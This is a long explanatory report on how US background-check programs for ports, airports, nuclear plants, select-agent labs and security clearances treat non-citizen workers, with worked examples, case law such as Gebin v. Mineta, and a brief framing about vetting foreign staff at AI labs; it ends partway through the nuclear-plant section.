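# How US critical-infrastructure vetting treats non-citizen workers, and what it implies for AI labs

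## Immigration categories and the four vetting programs

In the United States, people in many private jobs must pass a federally required background check before they can start work. They include dockworkers, baggage handlers, reactor operators and microbiologists who handle anthrax bacteria. Congress and federal agencies built the vetting programs for these jobs separately, to address different dangers, and each program has its own rules for non-citizens.

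For some critical-infrastructure jobs, citizenship makes hardly any difference, provided the worker is in the country legally. For others, the treatment of non-citizens depends on which country issued their passport. Foreign citizens normally cannot qualify for work with classified information. All of these rules rely on categories from immigration law.

### Citizens, green-card holders and visa holders

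Most Americans are citizens by birth, meaning they were born in the United States or one of several territories, or abroad to an American parent. Naturalized citizens acquired citizenship later in life, generally after meeting residency and other requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Citizenship and Immigration Statuses of the U.S. Foreign-Born Population*. A newly naturalized citizen meets a citizenship requirement just as a citizen by birth does, though an investigator may still look into the new citizen's relatives and finances abroad.

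Lawful permanent residents, usually called green-card holders, are not citizens but can live and work in the United States indefinitely. Refugees and asylees cannot or will not return to their home countries because of persecution. Refugees receive protection before they arrive in the United States, while asylees receive it after they arrive. Both can become green-card holders after a year.

Visa holders, legally called nonimmigrants, come for a limited time and a stated purpose. They include tourists and diplomats, but four visas matter most to employers of scientists and engineers: the H-1B, O-1 and L-1 work visas and the F-1 student visa. The U.S. State Department's *Temporary Worker Visas* page sets out the terms of the three work visas.

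- **H-1B:** for jobs in a "specialty occupation", open to people with at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.
- **O-1:** for people with extraordinary ability or achievement in fields such as science, business or the arts.
- **L-1:** for managers, executives and staff with specialized knowledge who transfer from a company's foreign office, after at least one of the previous three years with the company abroad.
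- **F-1 with work permission:** for students and recent graduates. Under Optional Practical Training, which UNC Charlotte's *Other Common Visa Types and Descriptions* explains, they can take a temporary job in their field of study.

An employer has to petition the immigration service before anyone can get an H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visa, so these workers' right to stay usually depends on one job. F-1 graduates hold their own work permits, but these soon expire.

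Workforce statistics often count the "foreign-born" instead of using these categories. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Foreign-Born* defines that group as anyone who was not a US citizen at birth. It includes naturalized citizens as well as green-card holders, students, refugees and people in the country illegally. A non-citizen is someone who is neither a citizen nor a US national today. Two researchers born in Beijing may therefore both be foreign-born when only one is a non-citizen, and a third, born there to an American mother, is native-born in the census. People born in American Samoa are generally US nationals but not citizens, so the Census Bureau counts them as foreign-born, while the port rules treat them like citizens.

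The foreign-born share of a workforce is in practice an upper limit on the share that a vetting rule about non-citizens could exclude, and the actual share is often much lower. Census surveys record country of birth, citizenship and year of entry, but not legal status. They can therefore narrow the estimate by separating citizens from non-citizens, but they cannot distinguish green-card holders from workers on H-1B visas.

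### What the four programs protect

The Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) is a card that lets dockworkers, truckers and merchant sailors enter the secure areas of ports and ships without an escort. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) decides who gets one through a security threat assessment, which covers identity, immigration status, criminal record and possible terrorism links. The assessment is meant to prevent a "transportation security incident", which the *Transportation* title of the Code of Federal Regulations defines as an incident causing significant loss of life, environmental damage, or disruption to transport or to an area's economy. The definition excludes ordinary strikes. Truckers who haul hazardous materials face the same assessment wherever they drive.

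Airports share the decision with TSA. Baggage handlers, mechanics and others who work around aircraft need a badge for the security identification display area (SIDA), where workers must wear identification. TSA requires the badge but the airport operator issues it, according to AviationPros' *How to Acquire a SIDA Badge* (2023). Applicants must first pass a security threat assessment, a fingerprint-based criminal records check and a training course. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the airport's security coordinator reviews the criminal record results. The program protects aircraft and the people on them. The Code's *Airport Security* part lists the dangers as criminal violence, aircraft piracy, and the smuggling of a weapon, explosive or incendiary onto a plane.

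The company that holds a nuclear power plant's operating license decides who may enter the plant unescorted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the rules and approves each plant's security plan, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, "only a licensee shall grant an individual unescorted access". The company must have high assurance that each worker is "trustworthy and reliable". The program exists mainly to prevent insiders from committing radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against the plant that could endanger the public through radiation. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization Programs* page, the commission issued the original rule in 1991 and tightened it by order in 2002 and 2003, after the September 11 attacks. The rule also covers people who never enter the plant if their duties let them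 affect its safety or security electronically from elsewhere.

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten health or agriculture. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, regulates 63 of them, and 230 laboratories and other entities held registrations in 2024. Each laboratory or other entity first decides which of its staff have a legitimate need to handle the material and sends their names to the government. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group then conducts a security risk assessment of each person. The program grants or denies access based on the result, as its *Security Risk Assessments* page describes. Congress wrote the aim of keeping these agents from terrorists and other criminals into the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*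 section.

### Lawful status, listed countries and citizenship

A vetting program can require non-citizens to have lawful status, bar the nationals of listed countries, or require citizenship.

TWIC best illustrates a lawful-status rule. Green-card holders, refugees and asylees can all apply, as can people on many kinds of visa. TSA's *TWIC and HAZMAT Endorsement Threat Assessment Program* lists the H-1B, L-1 and O-1 among the acceptable statuses. Nationality hardly matters, except that citizens of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau also qualify because of their countries' special agreements with the United States. This rule is easy to administer because TSA can confirm most people's status in federal databases. But a valid visa is poor evidence about a person's ties to a hostile government, so the rest of the check has to provide any real scrutiny.

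The select agent program bars some non-citizens by nationality. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, a "restricted person" who possesses a select agent commits a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. The definition includes non-citizens who are nationals of a state sponsor of terrorism, meaning a country that the Secretary of State has formally found to have repeatedly supported international terrorism. Green-card holders are exempt, but all other non-citizen nationals of those countries are barred, regardless of their record. Refugees and asylees get no exemption, so a microbiologist who fled one of these governments cannot work with a select agent until they receive a green card.

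A citizenship rule excludes every non-citizen, from any country and after any length of residence. Security clearances normally work this way.

Suppose an engineer from a designated country arrives on an H-1B, gets a green card six years later and becomes a citizen five years after that. This engineer would be eligible on arrival under a lawful-status rule, after six years under a country-list rule with a green-card exemption, and after eleven years under a citizenship rule. A colleague from an unlisted country with the same immigration history would not have to wait under the country-list rule, but would still wait eleven years under the citizenship rule.

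A worker in an eligible immigration category can still be denied. TSA can turn down an H-1B holder over a terrorist watchlist match or a prison term abroad of more than a year. A nuclear plant's reviewing official weighs job history, credit history, criminal record, references and a psychological assessment before letting anyone in unescorted. Programs also combine approaches. The select agent program applies a status test as well as a country list, because its definition of a restricted person includes anyone in the country unlawfully. The nuclear rule is closest to the lawful-status model. The company must validate the immigration status that a foreign national claims, and citizenship is not among the required elements of the background investigation. The rule relies mostly on individual assessment, a judgment about one person's record and conduct.

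### How a security clearance differs

A security clearance is a finding that someone is eligible to see classified information, which is information the government has formally determined must be protected from unauthorized disclosure. People often use the term loosely for any government background check. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register, sets the basic terms. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens are eligible. Naturalized citizens can qualify, and the order prohibits discrimination by national origin. An investigation must find positive evidence of loyalty, honesty and sound judgment, along with "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion", and officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

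The main exception for non-citizens is narrow and burdensome. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's page *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes a Limited Access Authorization for non-citizens whose work requires classified information. It goes no higher than the Secret level, covers one program or project, and ends when that project does. The executive order limits it to people with special expertise, where an agency has compelling reasons, and to information that the government could release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. The employer needs a disclosure decision or an export license beforehand, and a written technology control plan stating which staff may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Despite the Secret limit, the applicant undergoes a Tier 5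 investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access Authorization* part, the NRC normally uses that tier for "Q", the higher of its two clearance levels.

Nuclear regulation uses almost the same term for security clearances and for access to power plants. In the NRC's rules on classified information, an "access authorization" is a "Q" or "L" clearance. "Unescorted access authorization" at a power plant is not a clearance, and a technician can hold it without being eligible to see classified documents.

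The four programs control access to places and materials, whereas a security clearance controls access to information. The executive order forbids agencies to grant a clearance merely to let someone enter or move around a controlled area. It covers private workers only if their employer has a tie to a federal agency, such as a contract, license or grant. A trade secret is not classified just because it is valuable. The government would therefore have to change the purpose of clearances before it could extend them to every sensitive private workplace.

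The systems were also built to prevent different harms. The port, airport, nuclear and select agent programs are mostly meant to prevent violence, such as a bomb on a pier, a hijacked plane, a wrecked reactor or a released pathogen. Spying is a secondary concern in these programs. An espionage conviction permanently disqualifies a port worker, and the select agent checks cover reasonable suspicion that someone is an agent of a foreign power. Security clearances are mainly meant to prevent leaks of secrets.

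How to vet non-citizen workers is now a question for AI labs because their research staff are largely foreign-born and their most valuable asset, the model weights, is easy to copy. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. In June 2026, a federal order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the position of foreign staff at such labs a current policy issue.

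## Port credentials: a list of eligible immigration statuses

About 2.3 million people held a TWIC in December 2025, according to *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Section 1572.105 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the immigration statuses that TSA accepts for non-citizen applicants. The same list applies to the hazardous-materials endorsement that some truckers add to a commercial driver's license.

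### Who can apply

US citizens and other US nationals can apply. Under the current text of the Code of Federal Regulations, so can eight groups of non-citizens:

- green-card holders
- refugees
- people with asylum
- vocational students on M-1 visas at the US Merchant Marine Academy or a comparable state academy
- citizens of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau who entered under their countries' compacts with the United States
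- visa holders with unrestricted permission to work, except certain government informants, fiancé(e)s of US citizens and the fiancé(e)s' children
- holders of ten named visas that restrict their work, plus anyone whose status TSA judges comparable
- commercial drivers with Canadian or Mexican licenses who enter the country on business

Permission to work is restricted if it covers only a particular employer or kind of job. A manager on an L-1 visa can work only for the company that transferred them, while the manager's spouse, on an L-2, can work for anyone. Both can get a TWIC, but the manager's card comes with extra conditions.

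Besides the H-1B, L-1 and O-1, the ten restricted visas include four for business people from countries that have trade or investment agreements with the United States. These are the TN for Canadian and Mexican professionals, the H-1B1 for Chileans and Singaporeans, and the E-1 and E-2 for traders and investors. The other three are the E-3 for Australian professionals, the C-1/D for ship crews, and the B-1/OCS for business visitors who work on the Outer Continental Shelf.

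An ordinary F-1 student does not qualify for a TWIC, even with permission to work. TSA's *Required Identification Documentation*, a guide for applicants, accepts F-1 students only if they attend a maritime academy that sponsors them. The work permits it accepts include those for refugees and asylees, but not those for Optional Practical Training. A new robotics graduate who joins a crane manufacturer on F-1 status would normally have to wait for an H-1B or another eligible status. Until then, the graduate could enter a port's secure areas only with an escort who holds a TWIC.

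The list excludes no one because of nationality, and it names particular countries only to make their citizens eligible. A Chinese or Iranian green-card holder applies on the same terms as a Canadian one, and the green card is enough to prove identity and status. Every applicant, including those born in the United States, has to give a country of birth, so TSA has that information when it searches intelligence databases.

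Congress also left TSA little room to add a country list. Under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, TSA can deny a non-citizen a TWIC only if the government could refuse that person entry or remove them under immigration law, or if the person "otherwise poses a terrorism security risk". TSA would struggle to justify a bar on all Iranian green-card holders under that standard, because it would have to treat every one of them as a terrorism risk. The law on hazardous-materials endorsements gives TSA more discretion, but the agency chose the same immigration standards for both credentials in the original TWIC rule of January 2007, to treat transportation workers consistently.

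### How the visa list grew

TSA's first proposal, in May 2006, was much narrower and would have accepted visa holders only if they had unrestricted permission to work. Commenters pointed out that maritime employers often hired foreign specialists on restricted visas, and TSA added several of those visas to the January 2007 rule.

TSA's main worry was that a worker might keep a five-year card after losing the right to be in the country. Immigration status changes often, and the agency considered it hard to track in real time. Its computer system also could not yet issue cards with different expiration dates. So TSA made employers responsible for getting the cards back. An employer that sponsors a worker for a specific job should know when the job ends, and the visa usually ends with it.

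Soon after the January rule came out, companies asked the Coast Guard why two visas, the B-1/OCS and the H-2B, were not on the list. The Department of Homeland Security's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) Implementation in the Maritime Sector*, the rule of September 28, 2007, added the B-1/OCS but not the H-2B. The government issued about 4,000 B-1/OCS visas a year to seamen in offshore operations, who would probably have been unemployable there without a TWIC. These visas were also closely tied to maritime work.

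The H-2B, by contrast, is a general visa for temporary workers, and the department estimated that the government issued about 78,000 a year. Some went to maritime workers, but the department did not know how many. It thought a port employer would have difficulty retrieving the card because the employer would have little control over when an H-2B worker's employment ended. Nationality was not a factor in the decision on either visa.

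The September rule still gave H-2B workers and others a possible way to qualify. It introduced the clause that lets TSA accept a status comparable to those on the list, partly in case Congress created new visas. Companies had mentioned large port construction projects that relied on H-2B labor, and TSA said it might let those workers apply if the employer could collect every card when the project finished.

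The rule also dealt with 12 port facilities in the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory in the Pacific. Foreign workers there did not need US visas, so they had no status that TSA could accept, and the facilities stood to lose about half their workforce. The Coast Guard changed its definition of a secure area so these workers would not need a TWIC there. They still needed one to enter a regulated port elsewhere without an escort.

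TSA and the State Department later opened the program to some short-term business visitors. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a B-1 visitor can apply if the visa carries an annotation indicating that the visitor has shown an employer's need for port access. TSA's guide gives the wording as "TWIC Letter Received". The regulation does not name this group, so TSA presumably accepts them as having a comparable status. The visitor must have a visa, so a German technician who could otherwise make a short business trip without one would have to apply at a consulate before getting a card to repair a crane.

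### From application to expired card

Suppose an Indian engineer on an H-1B works for a company that maintains automated cranes at a container terminal. To apply for a TWIC card, the engineer goes to an enrollment center, gives fingerprints and pays $124. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Applicant information required for TWIC security threat assessment* requires the visa's type, number and expiration date, and an alien registration number or the number from the I-94 arrival record. The engineer also lists the employer's name, a job description and the port where they expect to work, although the card is not limited to that port. A Social Security number is optional, but leaving it out will delay the assessment and may prevent TSA from completing it.

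TSA confirms an applicant's H-1B status in federal databases and sends their fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal records check. It also searches terrorist watchlists, Interpol records and any other databases it considers relevant. Murder and terrorism convictions disqualify an applicant permanently. Felonies such as bribery, smuggling and immigration violations disqualify an applicant only if the conviction was within the past seven years or the release from prison was within the past five.

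The application does not ask about relatives abroad, foreign bank accounts or contacts with foreign officials. TSA might learn of such ties from an intelligence database, but it does not routinely collect the information an investigator would need to look for them. The assessment is better suited to finding a known terrorist than an engineer with a clean record who is under pressure from a foreign government.

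If the checks find nothing disqualifying, TSA issues the card. It normally lasts five years, though TSA can now set an earlier expiration date to match the visa. GAO reports that TSA monitors the engineer's eligibility almost continuously while the card is valid.

The engineer's card also depends on the job. If the H-1B status expires, the engineer must give the card to the employer, which must return it to TSA. If the engineer quits or is fired, the employer must notify TSA within five business days and return the card if it can. Under federal regulations, TSA treats the card as expired once the status or the job ends, whatever date is printed on it. An engineer who moves to a rival crane company would therefore need a new card, even with a new H-1B, while a green-card holder doing the same work could change employers and keep the old one.

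Employers' cooperation matters because many ports have no automatic way to spot a canceled card. Electronic readers check each card against TSA's Canceled Card List, but the Coast Guard currently requires them only at facilities that receive ships certified for 1,000 or more passengers. It has postponed the requirement for other high-risk facilities, such as those that handle dangerous chemicals in bulk, until May 2029. Elsewhere, operators can choose whether to check the list. Officials at one port told GAO that without readers they would not know if TSA had revoked an employee's card. At another, a worker whose card was on the list used his father's card to get in. If the engineer kept the card after leaving the company, a guard who only looked at it would see an expiration date that had not yet passed.

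### Appeals and waivers

When TSA finds a disqualifying problem, it sends the applicant an initial determination that explains the reason and how to appeal. The decision becomes final if the applicant doesn't appeal or ask for more time within 60 days.

An appeal is for someone who thinks TSA has made a mistake. An H-1B holder might appeal because a federal database still shows a visa status that the government has since extended. Baker Donelson warns that these databases are often outdated or wrong and agencies outside the immigration system often misunderstand immigration documents. A waiver is for someone who accepts the disqualifying fact but wants TSA to issue the card anyway.

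Waivers are available for many criminal convictions, but not for espionage, sedition, treason or terrorism. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for waiver of criminal offenses, immigration status, or mental capacity standards* (2022) allows only one immigration ground for a waiver, temporary protected status. The United States grants this status to people already in the country when war, disaster or other extraordinary conditions make it unsafe to return home. An F-1 graduate or an H-2B welder cannot request a waiver, even with a good record.

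People with temporary protected status can evidently enroll, but it is unclear whether they always need the waiver. The waiver regulation refers to this status "as described in" section 1572.105, but that section does not mention it. TSA's guide lists the status as acceptable without mentioning a waiver, while Baker Donelson describes these applicants as eligible under one.

TSA aims to decide on a waiver within 60 days, though it can take longer for good cause. If TSA refuses the waiver, the applicant has 30 days to ask for review by an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within federal agencies. The judge decides whether substantial evidence supports TSA's decision and cannot consider evidence the applicant did not first give TSA. The judge can read classified material without showing it to the applicant. Either side can then appeal to a senior TSA decision-maker, and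 the applicant can go on to a federal court of appeals.

Applicants whom TSA considers a threat because of information in its databases can take the same route. Someone who loses an appeal over immigration status cannot get a hearing before the administrative law judge and must go straight to the court of appeals.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

TSA has not amended its list of eligible statuses since March 2008. In February 2026, it replaced "non-U.S. citizen" with "alien" in several other regulations (TSA, 2026), but this did not affect anyone's eligibility.

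Far fewer people can now use the waiver for temporary protected status. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Mullin v. Doe*, which Morgan Lewis' *After Mullin* (2026) describes as reshaping the law on this status overnight. By August, the status had ended for people from Haiti, Syria and Yemen, according to *Immigration Updates*, a page for members of the food and commercial workers' union (UFCW).

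The biggest change for truckers came from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates their licenses. FMCSA's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), in effect since March 16, 2026, restricts the commercial licenses that states issue to drivers whose permanent home is abroad. According to the National Law Review, only holders of H-2A (farm worker), H-2B and E-2 visas now qualify. Drivers who cannot get a commercial license cannot get the hazardous-materials endorsement either. FMCSA wanted to improve road safety by limiting licenses to people whose driving history US consulates had examined.

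In February, the plaintiffs who had sued over an interim version of the rule challenged the final version in a federal appeals court. In July 2026, Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Rule Limits Commercial Driver's Licenses for Many Foreign Workers* (2026) still advised employers to check their drivers' immigration status.

TSA's and FMCSA's lists now barely overlap. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Non-Domiciled CLPs and Non-Domiciled CDLs* page shows that green-card holders can still get an ordinary commercial license, so they remain eligible for the endorsement. But of the three visas FMCSA accepts, only the E-2 is on TSA's list. Refugees and asylees meet TSA's immigration standard for hauling gasoline or explosives, but those without a commercial license cannot get one until they have a green card.

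## Airport badges: lawful status for most workers, citizenship for screeners

For most airport jobs, the immigration test is looser than the one at ports. Baggage handlers, mechanics and aircraft cleaners need lawful status and permission to work, but not a visa from a particular list. Passenger screeners, who work in the same terminals, must be US citizens or nationals. Congress introduced a citizenship requirement for them ten weeks after the September 11 attacks, and thousands of green-card holders lost their jobs as a result.

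### How a non-citizen gets a badge

TSA runs the port program itself, and port operators only verify the cards, according to GAO. Airports have a larger role because they inspect each applicant's identity and work documents, judge the criminal record, and issue the badge. TSA can order an airport to refuse or revoke a badge.

Suppose the Indian engineer who maintained port cranes gets a new H-1B to maintain baggage conveyors at an airport. The engineer normally can't apply for a badge alone, because the employer has to request it through a representative authorized to sign for its staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1542—Airport Security* (2002) requires anyone who can authorize other people's access to pass the same criminal check as the badge holders.

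Before taking fingerprints, the airport must see two forms of identification, at least one issued by a government and at least one with a photo. The airport also reviews documents showing that the engineer may work in the United States, according to *TSA Can Improve Aviation Worker Vetting* (2015), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

TSA forwards the fingerprints to the FBI and returns the results to the airport. A conviction within the past ten years for any of 28 kinds of offense, from aircraft piracy to felony theft, disqualifies the applicant. The rule covers convictions in any jurisdiction, so one from an Indian court would count, though it might not appear in FBI records.

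TSA then does its own checks. For a non-citizen, the airport must send TSA an alien registration or I-94 number, as on a port application. TSA checks each applicant against the terrorist watchlist and rechecks every badge holder whenever the list changes, which can happen many times a day. It also checks lawful status in SAVE, an immigration service database. It runs this search on everyone recorded as born outside the United States, including citizens who were naturalized or born abroad to American parents.

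Neither the regulation nor the inspector general's account of TSA's vetting includes a bar on any nationality. The airport records each applicant's country of citizenship, but the immigration test depends on lawful presence and permission to work. Some of the detailed requirements are in a nonpublic TSA security directive. In 2015, TSA's files listed at least 75,000 people with active badges as citizens of other countries, out of nearly a million badge holders. The auditors counted only records that lacked a passport number, so the total was probably higher.

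The inspector general gives "certain student visitors" as an example of people who may have permission to work. So the F-1 robotics graduate who could not get a port card could probably get a badge to repair an airport's baggage machinery.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1540—Civil Aviation Security* (2002) covers people who handle air cargo away from the airport, such as a freight company's warehouse staff. Their employer checks their identity and permission to work, and TSA conducts the threat assessment. Clearance lasts five years but lapses on the day a worker's lawful presence ends. If TSA's searches show that an applicant is deportable, it sends their information to the immigration authorities.

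### The 2015 audit

The inspector general examined how often TSA questioned the lawful status of applicants whom airports had already accepted as authorized to work. Between 2004 and the audit, TSA wrote to nearly 29,000 of these applicants about their status. It eventually refused more than 4,800 of them, about one in six, because they had not proved their status even after an appeal.

Someone with permission to work typically has lawful status too, so the two checks should rarely conflict. The auditors took TSA's refusal of 4,800 people as a sign that some airports were checking documents poorly. TSA refused them for failing to prove their status, and missing paperwork or an outdated database could explain some of the cases, so the refusals don't show that all 4,800 were in the country illegally.

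TSA also could not easily detect bad document checks. At larger airports, its annual inspections covered as few as one percent of workers' applications. Inspectors usually saw photocopies, which don't show a document's security features and can be hard to match to a face.

The audit also found that workers whose status was valid when they applied could keep their badges after their permission to work ended. TSA did not require airports to end a badge at that point, and airports did not set badges to expire on the same date. Airports rechecked permission only when a worker renewed the badge, every two years, or asked for another one. If the engineer's H-1B had run out a month after the badge was issued, the badge could have kept working for almost two more years.

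TSA agreed with all of the recommendations. Inspector General John Roth (2016), in *Securing Our Skies*, told a House subcommittee what it had done by February 2016:

- **Expired work permission:** in December 2015, TSA gave airports guidance to deactivate badges promptly when a worker's authorization ends. The inspector general considered the problem resolved.
- **Photocopies:** in October 2015, TSA changed its inspection manual so that inspectors would examine original documents.
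- **Weak checks at particular airports:** TSA was still reviewing its records to find out which airports had trouble determining lawful status. It expected to finish by the end of March.

The guidance on expired permission was weaker than the auditors had asked for. They wanted airports to put an end date on the badge, so that it would expire even if everyone forgot about it. Deactivation works only if the airport tracks the date or someone reports the change. Neither method would catch an H-1B worker fired two years before the visa expires, unless the employer reports the firing, as the port rules require.

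### The citizenship rule for screeners

Before the September 11 attacks, private contractors employed the people who searched passengers and their bags. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, signed on November 19, 2001, created TSA and made screening a federal job. Section 111 of the act required screeners to be US citizens, with no exception for people already doing the job. TSA had a year to replace the old workforce.

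An industry group quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Screeners Threaten Walkout* estimated that 25 percent of about 20,000 screeners were not citizens. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Screener Curb Is Rejected* (2002) gave the same share for a workforce of 28,000, which would be 7,000 people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) put the number affected at about 8,000. Most of them had already lost their jobs by mid-November 2002, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court in CA Blocks Government from Denying Airport Screener Jobs*.

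The losses were concentrated in cities with many immigrants. The Nation's *The Great Airport Fire-Off*, which opposed the rule, gave higher figures for several airports than the Los Angeles Times did.

| Airport | Non-citizen share of screeners |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 80% (The Nation); more than 50% (Los Angeles Times) |
| Washington Dulles | 80% (The Nation); more than 50% (Los Angeles Times) |
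| Miami | 70% (The Nation); more than 50% (Los Angeles Times) |
| Sacramento | more than 50% (Los Angeles Times) |
| Los Angeles | about 40% (both) |

San Francisco's screeners' union estimated that 60 to 80 percent of the airport's 1,200 screeners were non-citizens. Dollars & Sense's *Immigrant Workers in the Crosshairs* put the number at more than 800, which is consistent with that estimate. Many were Filipino. The Philippine Star's *Pinoy airport screeners in US may lose jobs* (2002) reported that about 2,000 Filipino green-card holders nationwide stood to lose screening jobs.

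Erlinda Valencia had worked as an airport screener in San Francisco for 14 years. Her company had honored her for finding a toy grenade in one search and a loaded handgun two weeks later. She had not become a citizen because she was petitioning for visas for relatives in the Philippines, and she would have had to wait longer for them as a citizen than as a green-card holder. She lost her job in November 2002. Ashok Malakar, another San Francisco screener, was a year away from citizenship.

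The immigration service refused to speed up screeners' citizenship applications. The Bay Area Organizing Committee, a coalition of congregations and community groups, had asked for faster processing, according to the Catholic magazine Commonweal. The coalition also wanted TSA to hire screeners provisionally until they could apply for citizenship, and it wanted the government to help retrain those who were laid off.

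### The arguments in Gebin v. Mineta

In January 2002, the ACLU sued the Secretary of Transportation, Norman Mineta, on behalf of nine screeners in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Eight had green cards, and the ninth was a US national from American Samoa. The lead plaintiff, Jeimy Gebin, had served three years in the US Army before becoming a screener.

The plaintiffs mainly objected that the rule was inconsistent. The ACLU pointed out that non-citizens could still work as pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and baggage handlers. Some of these jobs offer more opportunity to sabotage a plane than screening does. Non-citizens could also serve in the National Guard, whose armed members were then stationed at checkpoints alongside screeners facing dismissal. The ACLU's lawyers added that no government report had linked failures in aviation security to screeners' citizenship, and that dismissing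 thousands of experienced staff could make airports less safe.

The government replied that the September 11 attackers were non-citizens who had penetrated the US aviation system. It argued that Congress could reasonably ask screeners to formalize their "loyalty" and "commitment" by becoming citizens, and that a citizen workforce would help restore public confidence in flying. It also cited precedents that let the government reserve certain jobs for citizens.

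The strongest point in the government's favor was that screeners were becoming federal employees. Even The Nation conceded most federal jobs already required citizenship. Pilots and baggage handlers work for private companies, so Congress could treat them differently without claiming they were less dangerous. But this argument is about who should work for the government, and it does little to show that a green-card holder is more likely to let a bomb through. It also doesn't explain why the Army could accept Gebin when TSA could not.

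In November 2002, Judge Robert Takasugi sided with the screeners in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim*. He started from the general rule that courts apply strict scrutiny when a government excludes non-citizens. Under this test, the government must show that the exclusion is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The government wanted the far more lenient "rational basis" test, which requires only a reasonable connection between the rule and its purpose. Two exceptions to the general rule might have allowed that.

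The first exception covers jobs central to representative government. The Supreme Court had applied it to police officers, because they have wide discretion over the public, and to schoolteachers, because they prepare children for citizenship. Takasugi found that screeners had no comparable discretion and described their work as closer to a common occupation.

The other exception gives Congress and the president more freedom in immigration and naturalization. The Supreme Court had relied on it to let Congress deny some Medicare coverage to green-card holders with less than five years' residence. In *Mow Sun Wong v. Campbell*, a federal appeals court had upheld a presidential order limiting civil service jobs to citizens and nationals, partly because it encouraged immigrants to naturalize. Takasugi thought the screener law was different because it banned all non-citizens, including US nationals,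 however long they had lived in the country. Nationals are not immigrants, so excluding them could not be an exercise of immigration power.

Takasugi therefore applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that aviation security was a compelling interest, but could not conclude at such an early stage that excluding every non-citizen was the least restrictive way to serve it. His ruling only allowed the case to go ahead.

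Two days later, on November 15, Takasugi issued a preliminary injunction in *Gebin v. Mineta* (2002) against enforcing the requirement while the case continued. The ruling came too late for most screeners, because TSA had already filled nearly all the jobs with citizens. The Justice Department also said the injunction protected only the nine plaintiffs, because the suit was not a class action.

On November 25, 2002, ten days after the injunction, Congress amended the law to open the job to US nationals but not to green-card holders. In May 2003, the Ninth Circuit canceled the injunction in *Gebin v. Mineta* because of the amendment and told Takasugi to reconsider the request under the amended law. It did not rule on whether the citizenship requirement was constitutional.

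The amendment badly weakened the screeners' case. Takasugi had relied heavily on the exclusion of nationals to distinguish the screener law from earlier precedents. Once Congress ended that exclusion, the law limited jobs to citizens and nationals, just like the civil service order that the Ninth Circuit had upheld in *Mow Sun Wong*. The plaintiffs could still argue that a total ban on green-card holders went too far, but they would have had to overcome that precedent. TSA can still hire only citizens and nationals as screeners.

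### Different procedures for pilots and mechanics

Non-citizens can hold certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, aircraft mechanics and others. But they get less protection than citizens if TSA decides they are a security threat. Losing a certificate is more serious than losing a badge, because the holder cannot do certified work at any airport.

The standard is the same for everyone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, TSA need only suspect that someone poses a threat to aviation, transportation or national security. TSA's intelligence chief notifies the FAA and the certificate holder, who has 15 days to ask for the material behind the decision. TSA has 30 days to respond but will not release classified information. The holder then has 15 days to reply in writing and can hire a lawyer.

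The procedures differ only in who makes the final decision. Section 1540.117, which covers non-citizens, leaves it to TSA's deputy administrator. Under section 1540.115, which covers citizens, the deputy reviews the case first. If the deputy agrees that the citizen is a threat, TSA's administrator must personally review the file and reach the same conclusion. The rules date from 2003 and still contained this difference in June 2026.

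After the FAA acts on a warning from TSA, federal law also entitles citizens to a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, who does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. It gives non-citizens no equivalent right, including long-term green card holders. US nationals who are not citizens appear to be treated as non-citizens here, because section 1540.117 applies to anyone who "is not a citizen of the United States". A pilot who is a US national from American Samoa can therefore qualify as a screener on the same terms as a citizen, but would get the shorter review if the FAA acted against their pilot's certificate.

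## Nuclear plants: operators verify status and investigate the person

TSA makes the security decision for port workers, and it shares the decision with the airport for airport workers. No government office approves individual workers at a nuclear power plant. Instead, the plant's operator investigates each worker and judges whether the person is trustworthy and reliable, under federal regulation 10 CFR 73.56.

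### How an operator investigates an engineer

Suppose the Indian engineer from the port and airport examples gets a new H-1B to work for a contractor that maintains a reactor's control systems. The contractor can do much of the investigation for the operator.

The engineer first signs a consent form and supplies a personal history. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, refusing consent or falsifying the history is reason enough to deny access. The engineer can withdraw at any time, but other operators can see the withdrawal, so it would be hard to abandon one application and start again at another plant.

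Investigators question past and present employers, check the engineer's credit, and talk to references, who can't be close relatives or household members. Section 73.57 requires the operator to have the FBI check the engineer's fingerprints. A psychologist or psychiatrist gives the engineer a standard psychological test, which neither TSA program includes, and conducts an interview if the scores suggest a problem or the job is critical to the plant's safety or security. People with administrative control over plant computer networks count as critical, so this engineer would probably be interviewed.

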